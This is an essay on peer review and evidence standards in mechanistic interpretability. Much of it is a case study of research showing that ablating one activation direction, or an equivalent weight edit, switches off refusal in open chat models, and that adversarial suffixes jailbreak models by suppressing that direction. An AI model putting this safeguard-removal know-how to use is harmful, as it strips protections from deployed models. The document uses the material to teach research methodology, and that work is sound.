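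Under the *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* of the journal TMLR, at least three reviewers assess each paper that the editor sends out for review, and their reviews become public once all of them are in. Rejected submissions also stay online, so readers can see which claims reviewers found too strong.

### Venues for null results and replications

Several venues now invite findings that some researchers consider harder to publish. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors label a submission "Negative Results", which changes how reviewers apply the usual criteria. Authors must explain why something failed through careful experiments, conceptual argument or proof, though they need not offer a remedy. The result must also change how researchers approach an important question and contradict a popular belief. The organisers' example of a result that fails the last condition is that a linear classifier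 cannot separate classes with a curved boundary, which is important and easy to prove but would not surprise anyone.

These conditions suit a result such as the failure of SAE classifiers to beat simple probes, because many researchers had expected the SAEs to do better. They rule out most null results about a single attention head, however tight the equivalence bound. They also put careful null results at a disadvantage when nobody had a firm opinion on the question, which must happen often in a young field. A finding that a computation is distributed is a positive claim, so it would probably compete in the general category.

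NeurIPS has a separate route for replications. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) invites confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce a result. TMLR must first accept the paper and give it a reproducibility certification, which it reserves for work that goes beyond simple verification, for example by adding new baselines or ablations. The original paper must have appeared at a leading machine learning conference or journal in 2025 or later. A replication of the indirect object study is therefore ineligible, because ICLR published that study in 2023. The rule also excludes replications of work that a laboratory has published only on its own site, including much of Anthropic's research on circuits and SAEs.

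The reproducibility track at BlackboxNLP has no such cut-off. It takes papers of up to six pages, and reviewers assess them without knowing who wrote them. The organisers encourage random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on other datasets and models. Aaron Mueller, who co-wrote the wording audit with Joshi, is one of BlackboxNLP's eight listed organisers.

The track's criteria come closest of all these venues' to a standard for causal claims. A random baseline can show that a behaviour depends more on one set of heads than on others, which can't be shown by a raw effect alone. But the organisers only encourage these controls, and they don't ask authors to look for alternative mechanisms. The workshop's main track also includes tests of what can be decoded from a model's representations among its topics, so probing studies are in scope without an intervention as long as they claim only that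 the information is there.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has run three times, at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026. The announcement of the first, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), invited negative results, software, datasets and position papers alongside ordinary research.

For its second edition, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked authors to argue convincingly that their work improves our ability to understand networks through their internal states. The workshop's *Reminder* (2025), which repeated some key points from the call the day before the deadline, welcomes rigorous replications and critiques, as well as inconclusive work that clearly documents its strengths and weaknesses. It also warns that the workshop will not accept papers that downplay or omit significant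 limitations.

This rule is stricter than ICML's, which rewards candour about limitations but does not make omitting them a reason for rejection. It could catch some overstated causal claims. In the indirect object study, for example, every block of neurons kept running during the faithfulness test, and a paper that did not disclose this would break the rule. Reviewers still have to notice an omission and decide whether the limitation is significant.

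The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is non-archival. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) states that authors could submit papers that ICML had already accepted or that NeurIPS was still reviewing. A paper may therefore appear at both the workshop and a conference, and its acceptance at the workshop is little indication of whether its evidence would satisfy conference reviewers.

Reviewers may also disagree about what the field is for. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, planned the 2026 programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. A pragmatic reviewer might ask what a circuit is useful for, while an ambitious one might ask how much of the model's computation the circuit leaves unexplained. They could reach different verdicts on the same paper, and the criteria do not favour either approach.

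### Two papers under review

ICLR makes its reviews public. In those of the indirect object study, a reviewer criticised how Wang and colleagues had defined the task and, after reading their rebuttal, questioned their use of the mean logit difference instead of the mean absolute difference. That choice is a real statistical problem because errors in opposite directions cancel in a plain average.

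A researcher who had helped with the rebuttal later judged the criticisms correct and became more favourable to academic peer review partly because of them. The reviewers found the problem early, but it remains in the paper's best-known figure, the faithfulness score of 87 per cent, which is a ratio of two averages. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how much the scores for individual prompts vary.

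The second case concerns presentation. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (ICLR 2023) explains why a small network can suddenly start to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. One of the researchers later recalled that the team did the work it wanted to do and only then decided to seek publication. By this account, the team reshaped the story considerably to get the paper accepted, changing the emphasis more than the findings. The researcher regretted that the title included "progress measures", which are quantities that change gradually during training and reveal the progress behind the sudden jump.

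Two cases are too few to tell how often reviewers ask for more models, other ablations, stronger baselines or evidence of usefulness. Someone could count such requests in ICLR's public reviews, but would first have to identify the interpretability papers. Alice Rigg compiled an informal list of them for ICLR 2025 by skimming about 4,000 titles and searching for words such as "mechanistic", "sparse" and "feature". A keyword search of titles will miss some papers, so the total number of interpretability papers would be approximate.

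### Whether peer review is worth the effort

Some prominent interpretability researchers think the drawbacks of formal publication outweigh its benefits. The researcher who regretted the title considers writing a paper well valuable, but distinguishes this from getting it into a leading conference. In this view, the main drawback is that researchers choose projects and shape results to suit reviewers, whose preferences have little to do with what makes interpretability research good. Anthropic is therefore probably right not to pursue conference publication, and posting a preprint is an easy alternative.

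A related complaint is that mechanistic research does not fit the usual format of a machine learning paper. It is often qualitative, it rarely improves benchmark scores, and the field has no agreed way to show that an explanation is correct, so reviewers find it hard to judge. This can affect which research gets done, because a responsible supervisor may steer a doctoral student away from work that will be hard to publish.

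Defenders of peer review reply that the extra work is modest. In their experience, turning a draft that close collaborators can follow into a published paper takes 10 to 20 per cent of a project's time and often makes the paper considerably clearer and more rigorous. They concede that some of this effort is wasted, for instance on reformatting or on running an experiment with a predictable result because one reviewer insists, but estimate the waste at no more than 5 per cent of the project. Publication also reaches machine learning researchers who don't read safety forums.

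These estimates are personal impressions. The defenders count the time spent at the end of a project, while the critics worry mainly that researchers may drop a good question at the start because it would make a poor conference paper. Counting the hours spent on revisions would not detect this. The grokking team mostly avoided the problem by choosing its question before deciding to publish, though a student who needs publications may not have that freedom.

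Laboratories that bypass peer review often have other safeguards. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that leading experts rigorously check these laboratories' work in-house, but add that the wider research community has no equivalent assurance. Outside readers also can't see the internal reviewers' objections, whereas they can read reviewers' objections at TMLR and ICLR. Peer review can fail too, since the two conflicting papers on group operations both passed it. Readers who want to rely on a causal claim therefore have to look at the experiments, whether or not the claim was peer reviewed.

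### Growing submissions and AI-written reviews

Reviewers have less and less time for this kind of scrutiny. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, and the last two deadlines were only months apart. Single-author papers rose from about 9 to 24 per cent of submissions between 2024 and 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one paper rose from about 6 to 19 per cent, and one person was first author on six.

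The programme chairs, all specialists in the field, sometimes read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. They suspected that AI had written many of the papers. Before review, they ran one automated screen for abstracts that seemed heavily AI-written and another for invented references. A chair then read every paper that either screen flagged. The chairs rejected 59 papers, or 7 per cent of all submissions, for incomprehensible abstracts or flagrantly fabricated citations.

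The chairs also ran every paper and review through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a passage is AI-written. It flagged at least one passage in half of the 2026 reviews and every passage in 17 per cent of them. In 2024, almost all reviews appeared human-written. Over 90 per cent of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged, and heavily flagged papers were much less likely to be accepted.

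Reviews that seemed AI-written were also more favorable than human-written reviews to papers that seemed AI-written. Heavily flagged papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from the seemingly AI-written reviews and 3.08 from the human-written ones. These averages cover different sets of papers, so the chairs also compared the two kinds of review on the same papers, using the only 24 heavily flagged papers with at least one confidently classified review of each kind. On average, the AI-written reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher and gave higher marks on all four component ratings.

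The comparison controls for the quality of the paper but not for the reviewer. Reviewers who let a language model write their review may know less about the subject or spend less time on the paper, and either could make them more lenient. The 24 papers also can't show whether these reviewers are generous to all papers or only to AI-written ones, and the scores don't show whether either kind of reviewer noticed an unsupported causal claim. But conference organizers who rely on average scores should worry about any group of reviewers whose scores differ from the others' by more than a point.

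Pangram classifies text by its style, so it cannot detect whether AI ran the experiments or whether an author checked every sentence that a model produced. Reviews are often only a few passages long, so one or two classifications can determine whether the whole review counts as AI-written.

The best public evidence on the program's accuracy comes from the position-paper chairs at NeurIPS (2026), who used the same version. By default, the program divides a text into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags those it rates as more than 75 per cent likely to contain AI-written text. As a control, the chairs ran it on 159 papers that a conference on fairness and accountability had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. None had half or more of its windows flagged, but with only 159 papers, the true rate of such errors could still be almost 2 per cent.

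In further tests of only ten samples each, Pangram never flagged human passages that a language model had only proofread or lightly edited, but it also missed every passage in which AI had written the last 20 per cent or less. The results depended heavily on window size. When the chairs reduced the windows to about 100 words, the share of submissions with at least 90 per cent of their text flagged fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent. The workshop's percentages are therefore rough, but if Pangram's error rate is anywhere near as low as these tests suggest, the rise since 2024 is too large to dismiss as false alarms.

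Venues have responded in different ways. NeurIPS allowed AI in its position-paper track only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and rejected 178 submissions (18.4 per cent) for breaking this rule. TMLR has introduced annual quotas that depend on the number of co-authors. An author who submits only solo papers can submit two a year, or four if they also review for the journal. The workshop's chairs accept that AI-assisted research will continue. They suggest publishing authors' names on all submissions after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does, to make authors more careful about what they submit.

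### Continuous reviewing

Problems in interpretability papers often come to light after conference review has ended. In a position paper at the Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, Lan and colleagues propose continuous reviewing as a supplement to peer review. Researchers would post replications, critiques, negative results and unfinished experiments on a shared platform, where others could comment on or extend them at any time.

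Researchers already do much of this informally. Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the indirect object study, later tested its circuit with causal scrubbing. This method replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. The circuit recovered far less of the original logit difference than the published 87 per cent suggested. Variengien attributed the gap to causal scrubbing replacing activations more harshly and testing particular paths instead of whole heads. The result appeared in a forum comment, so someone who reads only the paper would not see it.

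Scattered discussion can also lead researchers to repeat work. When Heap and colleagues released their study of SAEs on random transformers, Samuel Marks replied on social media that researchers had already done the experiment at least three times. Lan and colleagues cite that exchange as an example of the knowledge their platform would preserve.

The platform would also record what each claim depends on. A claim that a circuit explains a behaviour might link to a plot, which depends on a metric. If someone showed that the metric was flawed, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following it. Researchers could also propose guidelines, debate them with links to experiments, and revise them as the evidence changed. Contributors would build a public record of reviews and partial results, which Lan and colleagues hope would give them a reason to do work that currently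 earns little credit.

One example audit concerns an invented medical model that labels patients' descriptions of their symptoms as urgent or non-urgent. A patching study claims to have found the components responsible for this labelling. The auditors reproduce its main results but notice that it measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they instead use the logit difference between the two labels, some components no longer matter.

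For example, before a patch, the model might give "urgent" and "non-urgent" a probability of 0.2 each and spread the remaining 0.6 over other words. Afterwards, it gives each label 0.4. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the logit difference between the labels is zero both times because the patch made both more likely without favoring either. An auditor with a guideline on which metric suits which claim can spot this quickly, but none of the venues' criteria are that detailed.

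Lan and colleagues also suggest, as starting points for guidelines, that researchers follow probing with interventions, try activation patching on several distributions of prompts, and check whether an SAE feature fails to activate on examples of its supposed concept. They stress that passing these checks should not count as proof that a study is right.

Lan and colleagues answer five objections to standards. The first is that practical success is evidence enough. They reply that somebody still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Second, some researchers fear that standards would stifle creativity. Lan and colleagues want only minimal requirements, and the community could remove any that proved arbitrary. The third objection is that some standards are hard to define, such as how well a steering method works. They would have auditors report their uncertainty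 in these cases instead of imposing a fixed threshold. The fourth is that the field is too young. They accept that it is young, but argue that it will be harder to organise once it has grown further. The last is that methods change too quickly. They answer that general approaches such as activation patching and circuit discovery are likely to last.

The last reply is reasonable for patching, which researchers have used for years, but less so for narrower tools. Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs lower priority after about a year of concentrated work on them, so detailed rules for evaluating SAEs could have become outdated quickly. The replies are also in tension with each other. Requirements so minimal that nobody would object to them, such as "use ablations", would not settle the most important disputes, like whether to replace activations with averages or with values from other prompts. Rules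 specific enough to settle those disputes would have to take a side.

The group-operations dispute that opens the paper is an imperfect argument for the platform. A shared record might have revealed sooner that the two accounts conflicted. But Wilson Wu and colleagues resolved the conflict with new theory and a demanding proof-based test, and a comment thread can't be expected to produce a research project of that kind.

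Nobody has tried the system yet. Lan and colleagues say it depends on active users, whom they have not recruited, and they hope to test the idea through surveys and workshops. They also leave open who would govern the guidelines and how to enforce them. Recruitment may be the hardest part, because the platform would need the same experts the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was already asking to volunteer as reviewers in 2026.

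## Preparing a strong result for peer review

Because the review criteria are so general, authors have to work out for themselves which objections to expect. Two guides by experienced researchers can help. Neel Nanda's 2025 post *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* draws on his supervision of more than 20 papers. The Bau Lab's *Week 11* contains course notes for students writing up an interpretability project as a conference paper. Neither guide tests whether papers that follow its advice are more accurate or more often accepted. Nanda says his advice is aimed more at finding the truth than at getting into conferences.

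*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported that removing one direction in activation space switched refusal off in 13 chat models, and adding it switched refusal on. Nanda, who supervised the project, uses the paper's abstract as a case study in his guide and explains the purpose of each sentence.

### From a notebook to a few claims

By the end of a project, a researcher has many results, some contradictory or only half understood. Nanda suggests listing everything learned, showing the list to someone else, and keeping one to three claims that the researcher would be willing to defend. He limits the number because readers seldom remember more than a few sentences. Each claim needs one to three key experiments. The researcher should also ask how the claim could be wrong even if the experimental results are right.

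The refusal paper comes down to three claims:

- In each model, ablating one direction stops the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.
- An equivalent, permanent edit to the weights leaves the model's other abilities largely intact.
- Adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, suppress this direction.

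Stronger claims need more evidence. Nanda distinguishes existence proofs, which report at least one example of something, from systematic claims that it happens across a wide range of contexts. One trustworthy example is enough for an existence proof. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix in one small model, so their claim about suffixes can only be an existence proof. Their claim about removing and adding a direction is systematic across models, since it covers 13 models ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. But within each model it is an existence proof, because they found one direction that works and did not try to find them all.

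Nanda's recipe for an abstract starts with an uncontroversial sentence about the topic, then states what nobody yet knows, what the paper contributes, the evidence, and why the result matters. The abstract of "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" follows this order. Its fourth sentence, which says that erasing the direction prevents refusal and adding it elicits refusal, is the most useful to a reviewer because it tells someone who reads only the abstract which experiments "mediated" refers to.

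The Bau Lab warns that reviewers of interpretability papers will ask why it matters where a concept is located. Arditi and colleagues could point to their weight edit, which showed that anyone with access to an open model's weights can cheaply disable its refusals. Researchers already knew that further training could do this. According to Nanda, the new part was doing it so cheaply with interpretability tools.

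### Experiments and controls

Arditi and colleagues compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions to get one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They chose the most effective candidate on a validation set, then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions that they had not used to find or choose it.

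The team measured refusal by checking answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by having a separate model judge whether the answers were harmful. These measures can give different results. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited model explained that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. If the team had counted only stock phrases, it would have recorded this as a successful jailbreak.

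The team ran the edited models on six standard benchmarks to check for wider damage. On five, scores changed by less than one percentage point on average, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on a test of school mathematics. All 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test covers topics close to those that models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracy theories.

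The suffix experiment compared the adversarial suffix with random suffixes of the same length. The direction stayed strongly active on harmful instructions followed by a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, its activation fell to about the level seen on harmless instructions. Without this control, a reader could suspect that any extra text would have had the same effect.

Nanda advises researchers to re-implement their most important experiments by a different route before they write anything up, since a bug can produce a convincing result. In exploratory work, where a researcher could have tested a vast number of hypotheses, he would distrust any result with a p-value above 0.001. He cites an analysis of 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74 per cent of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28 per cent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Those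 rates may not carry over to interpretability, where significance tests are less common, but testing many hypotheses can produce false positives there too.

### Looking for the experiment that could refute the claim

The next step is to list rival explanations and find experiments whose results would differ depending on which one is true. For the refusal paper, one rival is that the ablation damages the model so badly that it can no longer refuse, but the benchmark scores make this unlikely. Another is that the direction controls only the words that begin a refusal, such as "I cannot", and not the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by excluding directions from the last fifth of the layers, where such effects are most likely.

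A harder explanation to rule out is that the direction represents harm, and that the model refuses because it detects harm. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so comparing the two sets cannot separate harm from refusal. Separating them requires prompts where only one is present, such as harmful requests that the model answers. The team acknowledges that its "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

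Later researchers separated harmfulness from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction itself and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the positions after the instruction, which is consistent with calling it a refusal direction but does not prove that it is one.

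The most revealing test in the refusal paper is about system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. The table shows how often the edited models gave harmful answers to a set of 159 harmful requests.

| Model | With its default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
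| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama-2 models mostly did not give harmful answers with their default system prompt, even though the edit had removed the direction. A failed attack is not always a refusal, but these figures are strong evidence that Llama-2 can refuse without the direction in some conditions.

Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's contains only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues first suspected that this explained the difference, so they tested two of the edited Qwen models with the Llama-2 prompt. Those models still gave harmful answers to 75.5 and 78.0 per cent of the requests, so the wording of the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. They reported all this even though it limits the paper's headline claim.

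Authors should look for such problems before reviewers do. According to the Bau Lab's notes, reviewers look for reasons to reject because acceptance rates are about 25 per cent, and an original paper with one obvious flaw, even an unimportant one, often loses to a duller paper in which nobody can find anything wrong.

### What the title of the refusal paper licenses

In the codebook Joshi and colleagues used to audit wording, "mediates" is a claim about interventions, the middle rung of the causal ladder. The title matches its evidence because the experiments intervene by ablating and adding a direction. The title also says "a single direction" rather than "the refusal direction". But readers can take "single" to mean either that one direction is enough or that there is only one, and the experiments support only the first reading. The paper's text makes a stronger claim when it calls the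 direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", because the codebook places "necessary" on the top rung.

Later work has tested both readings. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues trained directions to switch refusal off and on instead of deriving them from average activations. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal. Combinations of these directions with positive weights generally controlled it too. This rules out the reading that only one direction controls refusal.

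These directions do not necessarily belong to separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore trained more directions, requiring that ablating one leave the others unchanged. Several of these still suppressed refusal more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the direction found by averaging.

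Training can produce an effective intervention at a place the model does not normally use, as the edits to random attention heads showed for truthfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by optimising suffixes to suppress one of their directions. The suffixes jailbroke the model 36 per cent of the time. Because the suffixes were optimised for this purpose, the experiment shows that text can affect the direction, but not that the model relies on it when it refuses an ordinary request.

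*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one direction covers every kind of refusal. It used 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline for different reasons, such as harmful content, missing information or a task beyond its abilities. The directions from these sets were related but distinct, typically with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one of them made three models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in style. For example, a direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it is not human.

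In the main results from Joad and colleagues, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts whichever direction they added. Almost any two directions would look alike at refusal rates this close to the maximum. They also report a similar pattern when the directions were added at lower strengths, which is better evidence that the directions share an effect.

The ablation results were different. On a test that pooled all kinds of refusal, ablating the direction from the core safety prompts stopped only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals, depending on the model. Ablating a direction averaged over all 11 sets stopped 70 to 87 per cent. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating a safety direction made safety refusals collapse. But the result for the averaged direction supports a version of the original claim, that one direction can suppress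 most refusals of many kinds if the prompts used to find it cover those kinds.

### A disclosure protocol and a wording checklist

Authors can do some of this checking before they submit. Lin and Liu propose a protocol with five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the method that is supposed to justify it.
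3. List the identification assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, an analysis of what changes if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

The checklist by Joshi and colleagues has seven items and is mainly about wording. Researchers using it write down what they measured, which rung of the causal ladder their method reaches and which rung their claim needs. If the claim needs a higher rung, they either add experiments or weaken the wording. They also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, the variations they tested (such as other prompt templates or kinds of ablation), and the models and tasks the claim covers.

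The table shows both tools applied to the refusal paper. It includes two claims that a reader might infer from the title but that the experiments do not establish.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible refutation | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models need the direction to refuse | Ablation in 13 models, 100 harmful requests | The ablation does no wider damage | Models refuse without it in other conditions, as Llama-2 seems to | "Ablating this direction reduced refusal on the requests we tested" |
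| The direction can produce refusal | Addition in 13 models, 100 harmless requests | The effect uses a pathway that is active in normal refusals | The effect depends on a dormant pathway | "Adding this direction induces refusal of harmless requests" |
| Only one direction controls refusal | None | No other direction has the same effect | Another direction works, as Wollschläger and colleagues found | "We found a direction that controls refusal" |
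| The direction represents refusal | It separates harmful from harmless prompts, and altering it changes refusal | It does not represent harm instead | It follows harm when harm and refusal come apart | "We call it the refusal direction because of its effect; its meaning is unclear" |
| The edit affects little else | Six benchmarks | The benchmarks cover the abilities that matter | Large losses on other tasks | "Scores on five benchmarks changed little in most models, but TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13" |
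| Suffixes work by suppressing the direction | One suffix in one model, compared with random suffixes | The suppression causes the compliance | Restoring the direction does not restore refusal | "In one model, a successful suffix suppressed the direction" |

Most of the permitted wordings are close to what Arditi and colleagues wrote. In their limitations section, for example, they call the work "more of an existence proof". The tools would mainly have moved these qualifications into the abstract and section headings, where more people read them. They would also have drawn attention to the assumption that no other direction has the same effect, which later work overturned.

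### Releasing code and data

Nanda recommends releasing code that runs on a fresh machine, with instructions, links to the data and model weights, and a notebook that demonstrates the main steps. Readers can also check the code where the text is ambiguous. Arditi and colleagues released their code and plotted the scores of every candidate direction in one model, so readers can see how unusual the chosen direction was.

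Other researchers may follow the code more closely than the paper. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over 128 prompts of each kind. Joad and colleagues used 32 and explained that this matched the earlier team's public implementation. Authors should therefore say which version of the code produced the published results and label any simplified demonstration.

Releasing a result like this one also carries a risk of misuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes it slightly easier to remove the safeguards from open models. They decided that publishing the method would not change the overall risk much, because further training could already remove those safeguards.

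### Writing up a mixed or negative result

A mixed result needs a different structure, because an abstract that opens with the positive half will mislead people who stop there. If the system prompt experiment were its own paper, the abstract would begin with the question of whether removing one direction disables refusal regardless of the system prompt. It would then report that the edit worked in three Qwen models with or without their default prompt, whereas three edited Llama-2 models gave harmful answers 61 to 80 per cent of the time without their default prompt and 4 to 23 per cent of the time with it. It would conclude that the effect of the edit depends on the model and the prompt, and that the cause of the difference is unknown.

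Suppose a team applies the same method to a new model and gets a negative result. The model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests before the ablation and 91 after it. It switches from refusal to compliance on six requests and from compliance to refusal on two. The drop is 4 percentage points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.6 to 8.6.

"We found no refusal direction" would be a poor summary, because it claims too much about the model and tells readers nothing about the experiment. A better abstract would contain three pieces of information:

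- **The question.** Does ablating a direction found by averaging activations reduce refusal in this model?
- **The effect that the experiment could have detected.** If two requests in 100 change towards refusal by chance, the experiment had about an 85 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 10 points. As a positive control, the same code reproduced the published effect in one of the original 13 models.
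- **A bounded conclusion.** The best direction found in this way does not reduce refusal by 10 points or more on these requests.

The team should choose the 10-point margin before seeing the results. The conclusion should also name the method, because a different search might succeed. In several models, especially those in the Qwen 2.5 family, Wollschläger and colleagues found that most directions obtained by averaging had side effects too large for the directions to be useful, while the directions they trained worked with fewer side effects. A team that tried only a few averaged directions could easily have blamed the model for a weakness of the method.

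Nanda values negative results on promising hypotheses but says many reviewers seem not to. Authors should therefore explain why the hypothesis was plausible, in this case by citing the 13 models in which the method had worked.

### Objections to this way of preparing a paper

The advice to build a paper around a persuasive story could encourage selective reporting. An author who has settled on three claims has a reason to leave out results that do not fit them, and reviewers cannot see unreported experiments. Nanda recognises the danger and tells authors to inform readers rather than persuade them. He recommends showing randomly chosen examples alongside the best ones, and recording which experiments came before and after the claim. He also looks for different kinds of evidence, because a second experiment adds little if the first already predicts its result.

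These safeguards depend on the author's honesty, and even a sincere prediction can mislead. Nanda says he worked out his account of the group-operation networks before seeing the key evidence and felt very confident in it, but later researchers had to revise it. A public log of every experiment, including abandoned ones, would protect readers better than relying on the author's good intentions.

Nanda tells the researchers he supervises to do the best science they can for most of the project and to package it for a conference at the end. If the packaging makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo those changes before posting it publicly. This avoids misleading public readers, but reviewers may have approved the worse version.

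People also learn to fill in checklists without thinking. Lin and Liu want conferences to add their protocol to existing submission checklists, and they supply templates for authors to copy. The templates save work, but they also make it easier to paste in assumptions that nobody has considered. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should be told to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, but this adds another task for reviewers who already have too little time.

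An author can tick a box that says "limitations discussed" without changing a word of the paper. Naming a result that would refute the claim takes more thought, and a reviewer can check whether the experiments could have produced that result. Joshi and colleagues' comparison of rungs is similarly useful, because a mismatch requires the author to change either the experiments or the wording. They offer their checklist as a way for authors to check their own papers, and they say it is not meant to raise barriers to publication. Neither group tests whether its tool improves papers.

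Finally, critics say that formal standards are premature in a field that is still working out its basic concepts. Lin and Liu answer that they impose no particular theory of causation and only ask authors to state the assumptions their experiments already rely on. They point to econometrics, where authors routinely state such assumptions. This has not ended disputes there, but they argue that it lets researchers judge causal claims by those assumptions.

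The refusal paper supports this answer up to a point. If a conference had demanded proof that no other direction controls refusal, the paper could not have met the standard, and a useful result might have appeared much later. A rule requiring its authors to say that they had not searched for other directions would have added one sentence to the paper. Conferences can reasonably require disclosure even in a young field, but a fixed threshold for evidence may be unreasonable.

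But disclosure covers only the assumptions that authors think of. It is also easy to avoid, because Lin and Liu's protocol applies only to papers that use causal language. An author could write that a direction "tracks" refusal and leave readers to draw the causal conclusion. To enforce the protocol, a conference would have to decide which words count as causal, and the annotators in Joshi and colleagues' audit often disagreed about that.
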